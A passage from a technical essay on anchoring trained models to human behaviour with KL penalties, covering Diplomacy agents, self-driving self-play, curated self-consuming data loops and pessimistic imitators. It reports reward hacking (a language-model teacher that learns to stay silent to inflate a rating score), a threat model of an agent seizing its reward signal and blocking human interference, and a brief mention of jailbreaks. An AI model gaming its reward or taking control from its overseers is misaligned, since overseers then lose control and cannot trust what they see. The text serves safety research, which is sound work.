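In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues made two changes to turn piKL into a training method. The first replaced the single λ with a probability distribution over several values. In each iteration of the search, every player draws a λ and follows the corresponding policy. The distribution can be read as a mixture of player types, some of whom mostly follow convention while others calculate. The agent plans against this mixture but chooses its own move at a low λ.

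The second change put this search, DiL-piKL, into DORA's self-play loop. The anchor learned from about 46,000 online games, using only moves by the better half of the players. The proposal and value networks both started from this human-trained model. In each round, the agents played games against themselves, the search computed a policy for every position, and the networks learned from the results. The anchor and the distribution of λ stayed fixed. Diplodocus-High trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and a second agent, Diplodocus-Low, trained with 0.0001 and 0.1.

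The proposal network learned to imitate the search at a randomly chosen λ, so it continued to suggest ordinary human moves alongside more optimised ones. These suggestions affect the bound because the search can choose only from the network's short list. If the listed moves together had a probability of only 1% under the anchor, the true divergence would exceed the divergence the search penalises by ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

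The new search considerably raised the average score of networks trained in the loop against a pool of other agents, but it did not raise the score of networks trained only to imitate people. The difference is probably due to the value networks. A value network trained on human games estimates what a position is worth if everyone goes on to make ordinary human mistakes, while one trained in the loop estimates what it is worth if the players are human-like but blunder less.

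### Two hundred games against people

The tournament had 62 human participants, from beginners to experts, and 200 games, each with six people and one agent. The players knew that one of the seven was an AI but not which one. Four agents played 50 games each. One of them, BRBot, had trained to play as well as possible against copies of the human imitator, with no penalty on its own moves.

| Agent | Average score | Elo rank |
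|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, human or AI, who played at least five games. A human who played 13 games came second. The two Diplodocus agents also had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error on these figures (one standard error) are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. The contractor who ran the tournament also ended many of the first 80 or so games too early. DORA's 13% is close to the 14.3% that an average player would get, so its strange conventions did not ruin its results against people.

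Three experts reviewed seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". One expert wrote that DORA kept starting fights it should have avoided and failed to cooperate with its neighbours.

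### Why staying human-like paid off

In the tournament, the Diplodocus agents chose their own moves at λ = 0.0001, except on the first turn, when they used 0.01. At 0.0001 the bound allows a divergence of up to 10,000 nats in a single position, which is too loose to keep their moves human-like. A move that people make once in a million turns would need an extra payoff of only 0.0014 to become the more likely choice. The penalty on the agents' own moves therefore can't explain why experts found them human-like.

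The fixed anchor worked less directly, by keeping human moves on the short list, making the agent's predictions of the other players human-like, and basing the value network's estimates on human-like play. An agent that predicts its neighbours will follow human conventions gets a higher payoff by giving support they will recognise, even with no penalty for doing otherwise. BRBot is further evidence of this, since only its simulated partners pushed it towards human-like play and it still came sixth.

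The shop's problem lacks this helpful feature. Customers understand the false claim about the van, so the selector doesn't penalize it. Only λ would limit how often the model made the claim, and a value as low as Diplodocus's would be useless.

The evidence that the agent stayed close to human play has a gap too. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how well the proposal network alone predicted people's moves, using positions from human games. During play, the complete agent added a strong search to that network, as AlphaGo Zero did, and reached positions that its own moves had helped create. They did not report the complete agent's KL divergence from human play. The experiments do show that a fixed anchor can keep a generator close to human choices through a long training run while the generator becomes much stronger. The researchers had plenty of human games to build the anchor from, and Diplomacy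 rewards players whom others can understand.

### A frozen anchor for driving

Being understood by others also helps in driving, which has become the method's main later use. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated drivers by self-play with a very simple reward, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward allows a car to arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so they added a penalty for diverging from an anchor, a frozen model that imitates human drivers. They credit the Diplomacy work for the idea. Earlier driving projects had used such a penalty with much less simulated experience or a much larger anchor.

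The new question was how much human data the anchor needs. The researchers tested each policy in 10,000 held-out scenes of recorded real traffic.

| Human driving behind the anchor | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain self-play) | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

A fixed anchor based on half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The best pure imitator in the comparison, trained on 52 days of driving, still caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. This suggests that a fixed anchor may need far less data than 46,000 Diplomacy games, at least when the system can learn its skill from about 60 years of simulated driving.

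But cars left the road more than twice as often with the 30-minute anchor as with none. The combined rate of the two kinds of failure fell only from 2.7% to 2.1%. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the simulated car, so the test can't show whether real drivers would find it easy to predict.

The penalty also reverses the direction used in Diplomacy. It uses KL(τ || π), which is more lenient about added behaviour than about lost behaviour. If people always brake at a certain junction and the trained policy swerves onto the pavement half the time, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The earlier argument still limits KL(τ || π) to R/λ, but a low value no longer caps the density ratio, so the quantilizer's guarantee about harm doesn't carry over. Jacob and colleagues note that tree search in chess and Go also implies this direction, and found that the choice mattered little for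 their results. But they measured strength and the prediction of human moves, and neither depends much on moves that people never make.

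## Adding fresh human data in every round

A fixed anchor keeps the loop near human behaviour by adding a penalty to the training objective. Developers can also keep it there by mixing new human examples into the training data in every round. In the shop, each month's training set would contain the drafts that the overseer picked and replies that staff wrote themselves. If the human share is large enough, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the drift that holds for any number of rounds.

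### The loop without human data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues studied a loop in which people choose among generated samples in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). They had in mind image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures per request. Users ask for a larger version of the one they like. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these choices, and later models may train on them.

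In each round, the generator draws n outputs, and a person picks output x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r is its reward. This is a noisy form of best-of-n. If two drafts differ in reward by 1, the better one wins 73% of the time. The next generator then matches the distribution of the picks exactly. Ferbach and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{k+1}}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_k}[e^{r}] + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_k}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

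where r_* is the highest reward that p_0's outputs can reach. The average keeps rising as long as outputs differ in reward, so it converges to the maximum and the variance shrinks to zero. If p_0 gives top-reward outputs some probability, the generator ends up as p_0 restricted to those outputs. A pass/fail filter would produce the same distribution if its test were "has the highest possible reward". Variety survives only among outputs that tie for first place.

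The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as planes, cats and trucks, so the human distribution here consisted of real photographs. The generator first trained on 50,000 photographs. In each of ten rounds, it produced 50,000 images, and a classifier, in place of people, selected 2,500 of them for training.

When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed a plane, the generator collapsed to producing planes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it rated most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became steadily more unequal. FID, a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, rose sharply in both runs. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the rise to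 the skewed proportions rather than to worse pictures.

They then repeated the confidence run with real photographs making up two thirds of the training data. The class proportions stayed roughly equal, FID changed much less, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

### How mixing caps the density ratio

Let a be the human share of each round's training data, and let m be the generator's largest density ratio relative to h. Selection from n drafts can multiply an output's probability by at most n. In the next round, an output x therefore gets a·h(x) from the human examples and at most (1 − a)·n·m·h(x) from the selected ones. In the worst case,

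$$m_{\text{next}} = a + (1-a)\,n\,m.$$

If (1 − a)n is below 1, this settles at

$$m = \frac{a}{1-(1-a)\,n}.$$

With two drafts and a 60% human share, the cap starts at 1, rises to 1.4 and 1.72 in the next two rounds, and settles at 3. With four drafts and an 80% share, it settles at 4. By the quantilizer's argument, expected harm in every later round is then at most three times the human level in the first case and four times in the second, whichever drafts the selector picks. Suppose the shop's selector always ranks the false claim about the van first. Repeated best-of-four without staff replies raised that claim's share of replies from 2% to 99% in four rounds. With 80% staff replies in every round, the share settles at about 6%.

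Ferbach and colleagues prove the same bound in different notation. They write λ for the ratio of selected to human data, (1 − a)/a, and require λ < 1/(n − 1), which is equivalent to (1 − a)n < 1. Their limit on KL(p_k || h) is the logarithm of the m above, or 1.1 nats for the 60% example and 1.4 for the 80% one. The condition means that the developer needs more than one fresh human example for every draft the selector rejects.

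Without selection, n is 1 and any human share above zero meets the condition. This fits research on model collapse, the loss of quality or variety in models that train on their own unselected outputs. Experiments on model collapse have had inconsistent results, which *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to explain. It proves that errors stay bounded if real data keep a constant share and if a small change to the original dataset has little effect on later generators. In its bound, the shift that builds up over i rounds is proportional to (1 − (1 − a)^i)/a, where a is the share of real data. With almost no real data this is close to i, so errors accumulate, but it never exceeds 1/a. If a tenth of the data is real, the total is at most ten rounds' worth of error. Selection requires a much larger share of real data, because the selector multiplies the same outputs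 in every round.

### Keeping human behaviour and limiting other behaviour

Human data preserve old behaviour better than they limit new behaviour, as did the data from earlier rounds that Meta mixed in for Llama 2. Every p_k contains a·h, so even a small human share ensures that the generator can still produce human behaviour, with KL(h || p_k) at most ln(1/a). Only a large share does much to limit how common non-human behaviour can become.

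The table shows both effects for exact best-of-four. The last column is for a reply that people write one time in a million and the selector always ranks first.

| Human share of training data | Cap on KL(h \|\| p_k), in nats | Long-run probability of the top-ranked reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 100% |
| 25% | 1.39 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 12% |
| 75% | 0.29 | 0.07% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.0004% |
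| 90% | 0.11 | 0.00015% |

When half the data in each round comes from people, the rare reply's probability passes 40% after twenty rounds, and KL(p_k || h) ends up at 5.6 nats or more. A developer who checked only whether the model could still write like the staff would be satisfied anyway. Raising the human share from 70% to 80% lowers the reply's long-run probability by a factor of about 30,000.

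### Smaller shares may be enough

Ferbach and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes that selection multiplies the best output's probability by n, but a noisy selector multiplies it by less. Suppose rewards differ by at most 1 and a person picks from four drafts. Even against three of the worst drafts, the best kind of output is picked only 48% of the time, so selection multiplies its probability by at most 1.9 instead of 4. With that factor, any human share above 47% gives a finite cap, compared with 75% under the paper's condition. This lower threshold doesn't apply to the table, because its selector always picks the top-ranked reply.

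The experiments weakly support the same conclusion. In the CIFAR-10 run with real photographs, selection kept one image in twenty. If each of those images had won a comparison among twenty, the condition would require more than 95% real data, but the run stayed stable with 67%. Ferbach and colleagues also tested two toy datasets of points in a plane, using pairwise choices and half real data, exactly the threshold. These runs stayed stable too, but they lasted only five rounds. At that threshold, the worst-case ratio grows by 0.5 per round, so it could have reached only 3.5 by then.

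Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, under the same condition on a, the mixed loop converges to a single distribution wherever it starts. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most (1 − a)n. That factor is 0.8 in both worked cases, so at most about 1% of the initial distance remains after twenty rounds. A generator that had already drifted would therefore converge to the same distribution, which a penalty with a moving anchor can't achieve. Whether the loop always converges with a smaller human share is still an open question.

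They also analyse an idealised selector that chooses from an unlimited pool of drafts. In that case, the paper's condition would require 100% human data. Zhao and colleagues show that any positive share of human data can be enough for convergence if people sometimes produce top-reward outputs, and they give a formula for the limit.

But a loop can converge to a distribution far from h. Suppose the pool is unlimited, half the training data is human, and a reply with a one-in-a-million probability under h has a reward 1 higher than every other reply's. The paper's formula puts that reply at about 21% of the generator's output in the long run. The loop is stable there, even though the reply is roughly 200,000 times as likely as it is under h.

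### Selectors who disagree, make mistakes or cheat

Real selectors' tastes vary. Zhao and colleagues model this by adding random variation to each rating. With an unlimited pool, selection depends on the average of e^(rating), which favours outputs that divide opinion. A reply that everyone rates 1 scores 2.7. A reply that half the raters rate 3 and the rest rate −2 scores 10.1, although its average rating is only 0.5. Without human data, the loop would move towards the second reply, which half the raters dislike.

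Such a loop is also sensitive to small changes in the reward. If two greetings are equally good and equally common, the loop keeps each at 50%, but a tiny increase in the reward for one eventually eliminates the other. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with enough human data, small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the generator.

Selecting outputs with conflicting reward functions can preserve some variety even without human data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) models a loop that uses one reward function for a fraction q of its selections and a conflicting one for the rest. If the two functions favour clearly separate groups of outputs, and all other outputs score low enough on both, the generator converges to a mixture of the two groups. The groups' shares approach q and 1 − q as the separation grows.

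If one overseer in the shop makes 70% of the picks and strongly prefers short apologies, while another makes 30% and strongly prefers the false claim, the generator would end up producing about 70% short apologies and 30% false claims. It would stop giving the honest delivery date. This is more varied than a total collapse, but the proportions depend on who makes the picks rather than on how often staff write each reply.

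*The Alignment Game* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, studies a loop in which a model's owner filters the outputs before the public chooses among them. It finds that small differences between the owner's and the public's preferences can change where the loop ends up. In some cases the result is a lowest-common-denominator compromise, and in others the owner's preferences dominate.

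Some selectors may be hostile. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a rival's platform. They show that users' average reward still rises if the hostile scores are positively correlated with the users' own, but may fall if they are negatively correlated. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users liked planes most and trucks least, and an attacker reversed 20% of the recorded preferences. When the attacker chose which preferences to reverse, the generator ended up producing mostly the least-liked classes. Random reversals did much less damage, though the results varied a lot between runs.

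Adding real photographs moved the class proportions back towards those of the real data, but it didn't restore the users' favourites. Wei and Zhang conclude that real data are not a sufficient defence, which is fair if the goal is to please users. The result is more encouraging for limiting drift, because the cap on the density ratio holds whatever the selector's motives, even if they are entirely hostile.

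### What the human share costs

Stronger selection requires more human writing. If the shop trains on 1,000 selected replies a month with an 80% human share, its staff have to write 4,000 new ones. Llama 3 used 10 to 30 drafts per prompt. Meeting the condition would take more than 9 human examples for each selected reply with 10 drafts, and more than 29 with 30 drafts. Fu and colleagues write that the supply of real data online is nearly exhausted.

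Text that looks human may come from a model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, already contains generated ones. With four drafts and a nominal 80% human share, the guarantee no longer holds if one in sixteen supposed staff replies is really a selected model reply, because the true human share is then only 75%. Outputs from other companies' models can enter the data in the same way. Ferbach and colleagues analyze only a single model, but Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study loops in which several models train on one another's outputs.

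The human examples also hold back the generator's skill. For exact best-of-n with a share that meets the condition, the long-run probability that the generator's reply outscores a human one is

$$\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{n-1}{2a(n+1)}.$$

This gives 61% for two drafts with a 60% human share, and 57.5% for four drafts with an 80% share. A single round of best-of-two, with no human data mixed in, reaches 67% and never makes an output more than twice as likely. No combination of n and a that meets the condition does better than 67%. In the exact calculation, a developer who wants this guarantee would do better to run one round of best-of-two and stop. A real loop might still gain from further rounds, since a network can generalise from its selected outputs to new problems.

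The method is least suited to tasks where no human has reached the level the developer wants. A Go program whose training data were always 80% professional moves would keep playing like a professional most of the time. Using only the best players' games would raise the cap on its skill, but the cap would still depend on how those people play.

If nobody has solved a problem, there are no human solutions to add. The developer can still report that 80% of the training data is human, but all of that human data comes from other problems, so the cap doesn't apply to this one. Having people rewrite the model's own solutions, as DeepSeek did for R1, wouldn't restore the cap, because the content would still come from the model's selected outputs.

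Ferbach and colleagues' proof also covers mixing in samples from the base model, p_0, instead of human data. These samples are easy to generate for any prompt, but the cap is then relative to p_0 and reflects p_0's errors. On an unsolved problem, nearly all of p_0's attempts are wrong, so a developer who used them for 80% of the training data would mostly be training the generator to give wrong answers.

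## When the anchor is itself a model of people

A fixed anchor and a large share of base-model samples both tie the generator to p_0, which is only a model of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to p_0 does not guarantee staying close to people. They also argue that the gap is widest in situations unlike the training data, and that collecting more human data barely narrows it.

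### Two small distances and an infinite one

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that guarantees that two towns each within ten miles of a third are within twenty miles of each other. Coin flips provide a simple counterexample.

Suppose a person never flips heads, and an imitator flips heads 1% of the time. The imitator's training error, KL(human || imitator), is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the generator copies the imitator exactly, KL(generator || imitator) is zero, but KL(generator || human) is infinite because the generator sometimes flips heads and the person never does. Making the imitator's heads rarer but still possible brings its training error arbitrarily close to zero, while KL(generator || human) stays infinite.

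The problem again comes from the direction of the KL divergence. Imitation training hardly penalises an imitator for adding a rare behaviour of its own. When that imitator serves as the anchor, the generator can copy the behaviour without penalty.

In familiar situations, more data tightens the anchor, though slowly. An imitator trained on 10,000 staff replies to late-parcel messages, none of which threatened legal action, might reasonably assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a threat in the next reply. A generator that always threatened customers would be 9.2 nats away from it. After a million such replies, the distance would be 13.8 nats.

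### What the archive cannot rule out

Suppose a customer finds a stranger's passport in a parcel, which has never happened before. One possible rule is "answer as the staff would". Another is "answer as the staff would until someone mentions a passport, then do whatever scores highest". The shop's archive contains no passports, so both rules fit it equally well. A careful imitator gives the first rule a higher probability because it is simpler, but cannot rule out the second. An optimiser can adopt the second rule's behaviour, and its KL divergence from the imitator depends only on how much less probable that rule was than the first. Another million messages about late parcels would not make the second rule less probable, because both rules fit those messages equally well.

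Cohen and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A one followed by a hundred zeros has low complexity, while a typical random number of that length needs about 330 bits. For an event, K is the length of the shortest program that recognises it.

The imitator, ξ, uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can run exactly. It considers every program that might be generating the human's actions, gives each one a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and updates the weights according to how well each program predicts the data.

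Now let U be the agent's scoring rule, x the history so far, and E an event that has just happened for the first time. For any score v below the best achievable, the theorem says that some policy π has an expected score above v and satisfies

$$KL(\pi\,||\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\,\ln 2,\qquad \Delta = d+K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(x)\big).$$

The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, whatever it observes. (The paper prints Δ divided by ln 2, which is a looser bound but still true.)

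### The proof, step by step

The proof starts with a program that searches for a policy scoring above v. For every program s included in ξ, Cohen and colleagues build a second program, s′, that runs s until E has happened and then runs the policy that the search found. s′ is at most Δ bits longer than s, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of s.

Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions, so no amount of data can change the ratio of their weights. The weights of all the original programs sum to one. When E happens, the modified programs must therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and all of them now predict that the agent will follow π. For any sequence of actions a from then on,

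$$\xi(a)\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi(a).$$

The logarithm of the density ratio is then at most Δ ln 2, which proves the theorem. If Δ were 30 bits, the imitator would give the policy a probability of at least about one in a billion, and an agent could follow the policy for the rest of its lifetime while the logarithm stayed at or below 20.8 nats. The bound doesn't rise with time because each action that follows π is further evidence for the modified programs, so ξ assigns higher probability to later actions that follow π.

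A realistic Δ might be much larger. A thousand bits, or about 125 characters of code, would require 693 nats, far too much for a single conversation with a limit of 10 nats. But a limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow that much over about 70,000 tokens.

The last term in Δ is the hardest to interpret. To determine when to stop searching, the program needs the target score multiplied by the probability that ξ gave to the history. Cohen and colleagues point out that a suitable choice of v makes this product a simple number. A longer history could still raise the term, but only slowly. For a history that carries a trillion bits of information, about 50 bits would be enough to specify a target of at least half the best score, and each additional bit would roughly halve the remaining gap.

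### Why more human data barely helps

The theorem has no term for the number of human actions in the training data. More data matters mainly because it includes more of the simple events, so those that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

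The proof relies on counting the agent's actions. "This is action number T" can be true only once, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. An agent could copy the imitator, which uses none of its KL budget, until it reaches such a number, but the result puts no limit on how long that takes. After its billionth action, for example, an agent would need nine billion more to reach its ten-billionth. In practice, ordinary new situations seem a greater worry than these numbered actions. Developers of self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite their huge datasets. Even the anchor in Diplomacy, which performed very well, had learned only from positions that human players reached.

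The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy lies within a certain distance of the imitator. Cohen and colleagues conclude that this is dangerous by adding that the score is imperfect, so near-maximal scores are likely to be bad. In their example, an agent can permanently secure the highest reward only by taking control of the reward signal and preventing people from interfering. They also assume that the agent plans well enough to find such a strategy. The theorem would not imply any danger if good customer service were enough to get a high score.

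Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which measures how much probability two policies assign differently, would be worse. Under such a limit, the best-scoring policy raises the probability of only the highest-scoring actions, even if the anchor copies people perfectly. With a limit of 0.01, about 1% of the policy's actions could be ones that no person would ever take. A KL limit would forbid any action to which the anchor gave zero probability.

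### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model. In their experiment, an agent writes a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral-8x7B, a base model trained to predict text, writes the student's. Mixtral is also the anchor. Another model rates how positive each of the student's replies sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward is the sum of the ratings. The conversation ends after 256 tokens.

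The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat of divergence, as most developers do, but could not find a weight that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so heavy that the agent learned nothing. Instead, they built a network that held the total divergence of each conversation to a budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

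With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the rating model scored an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. Silent turns use few tokens, so many of them fit into one conversation. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used much of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so further silent turns used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget moving towards the same behaviour but achieved it less consistently.

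GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, rated Mixtral's own conversations above those of the 10-nat agents in about 85% of comparisons, and above those of the 20-nat agents in about 89%. Doubling the conversations' length without raising the budget halved the divergence per token, but silence remained about as common with 10 nats and became more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence instead of divergence per token.

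Cohen and colleagues also estimate how far the agent had moved from people. If an agent always shows some behaviour and is within 10 nats of a reference, the reference must show that behaviour at least once in about 22,000 tries on average. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to lines such as "I didn't want to bother you". They infer that the agent was probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, although it was within 10 nats of Mixtral.

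This is a judgement about plausibility, since nobody measured the human rate. It also depends on how consistently the agent fell silent. If only half its conversations showed the pattern, people could show it as rarely as once in two billion conversations without the divergence exceeding 10 nats. Web text also contains blank forms and templates, so it may be correct for Mixtral to assign some probability to empty lines.

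Cohen and colleagues say that Mixtral and the training method were both too weak to test the theorem directly. Silence earned a high reward and was simple, but it wasn't simple because it was optimal, so the experiment doesn't support that step of the theory. It does show that an optimiser with a modest budget can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people would seldom follow. The researchers think this helps explain why true scores fall as a generator moves away from its starting model.

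In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The commenter suggests also applying the KL penalty to summaries of the text, because a strange conversation might also look strange in summary. Summarising can never increase KL divergence, so a 10-nat limit on the full text already limits the summaries to 10 nats. The idea could help only if the summaries had a tighter limit.

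### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proposes a remedy: an anchor that never gives an action more probability than the humans would. Suppose three models of the shop's staff fit the archive equally well but make different predictions about the passport.

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
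| "Please send it back" | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| "We will call you" | 30% | 40% | 40% | 36.7% | 30% |
| "Keep it" | 0% | 0% | 10% | 3.3% | 0% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the probabilities its models give each output, so a generator that always writes "keep it" diverges from it by only ln 30, or 3.4 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest probability instead, which is zero for "keep it", so the divergence is infinite. The lowest probabilities for all the outputs add up to 80%, and the other 20% of the time the imitator asks a human what to do.

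To decide which models to consult, the imitator ranks them by their current weight. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the starting weight of the correct model of the human, the correct model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The minimum can then never exceed the human probability, and so

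$$KL(\pi\,||\,\text{pessimistic imitator})\;\ge\;KL(\pi\,||\,h).$$

A policy within 10 nats of this anchor is therefore within 10 nats of the humans, even in a new situation. This replaces the principle "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The guarantee can require a very cautious choice of α. If the correct model takes 100 bits to describe, α must be below about 10^(−32) to keep that model in the set with 99% confidence. The set may then include models that look extremely unlikely, and any one of them can reduce the probability of a sensible reply to zero.

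The imitator asks for human help less often over time, because the cubes of its probabilities of asking have a finite sum, but it may never stop asking. If the chance of asking at step t fell as t^(−0.4), the sum would still be finite, and the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps. Each request adds fresh human data where the models disagree, whereas adding a constant share of human data in every round does not target those disagreements.

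Nobody knows how to build a faithful version of this imitator, because the exact one has to consider every program. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of trained models might be a step toward one. But they are reluctant to endorse this where mistakes could be catastrophic without a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a practical algorithm related to the minimum. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output, divided by the average of all the models' probabilities for it. After R rejections, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, even if nobody knows which models those are. With s = 2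 and R = 2, the three models in the table would never produce "keep it" and would abstain only 1% of the time.

The algorithm's main limitation is that it could abstain often, because even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they write. It also fails if the models share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues give the example of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training), which often work on many models. Imitators trained on the same archive might also share gaps.

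In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that an agent that can ask a mentor for help must, in general, either ask constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. The exception is when the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the positive result to agents that must also earn rewards in environments where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average shortfall against its mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both approach zero. This requires that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones, which is in doubt when a situation is new. Progress can also be very slow. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the guaranteed upper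 limit on the shortfall per step falls as the 22nd root of the number of steps, so cutting it tenfold takes 10^22 times as many steps.

Another approach is to use a pessimistic reward model instead of the anchor. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), removing the KL penalty badly hurt a generator trained with an ordinary reward model but improved one trained with a pessimistic reward model. The improved generator moved far from its base model, so a pessimistic reward model may protect output quality but does not keep outputs human-like.

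The pessimistic imitator could also prevent useful behaviour. One LessWrong commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. People can recognise that a system has cured malaria, for example, even if it took steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this. They aim for performance that is "decently superhuman" and not catastrophic, and offer no route to the best possible performance.

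### When the imitator is too sure

An anchor can also fail by being overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots whose anchors were neural networks trained on expert movements. For each situation, the network predicted an average movement μ₀ and a spread σ₀. Away from the expert's recorded movements, where the network ought to be least certain, σ₀ fell almost to zero.

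If the robot's own policy has average μ and spread σ, its KL divergence from the anchor is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12.$$

Suppose the two averages differ by 0.5 and the robot's spread is 0.1. With an anchor spread of 0.1, the divergence is 12.5 nats. With an anchor spread of 0.01, it is about 1,300. The penalty then forces the robot towards the anchor's prediction, which is little more than a guess, and training becomes slow and unstable. Setting a minimum spread would limit the penalty, but the penalty would still pull the robot towards the same poor guess. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a type of model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and their robots learned much better.

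Their remedy loosens the anchor in unfamiliar situations, which are the ones Cohen and colleagues' optimiser exploits. An anchor that must always recommend an action has to either strongly favour a guess or allow many actions that people would not take. The pessimistic imitator avoids this choice because it can decline to act.

### Imitation without an optimiser

None of this shows that a pure imitator is dangerous. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to a catastrophic policy in some new situation. If it samples from its predictions, it will begin that policy about once in a billion such situations, while an optimiser might choose it every time. So Cohen can consistently hold that optimising against an imitator is risky and, in his paper with Hutter, that pure imitation is probably safe.

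Cohen and Hutter rebut a counterargument from the researcher David Krueger that resembles the theorem. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler instruction than "achieve X as a person would", so an imitator might learn the first. They reply that an imitator has to explain all its data, and most human actions are plainly not optimal. A model that is human in most contexts and optimal in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome". The modified programs in the proof are cumbersome in exactly this way. Their extra length makes them improbable. That is enough to reassure someone who only samples from the imitator, but an optimiser can still exploit them.

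A harder objection is that an advanced imitator may not imitate well. Nobody has ever had the chance to take total control of humanity, so no record shows what a person would do with that chance. An imitator that ran much faster than a person, or in thousands of copies, would often be in situations that the records do not cover. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, in some control tasks, a simple imitator can have a small training error on the expert's data and still make errors in use that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

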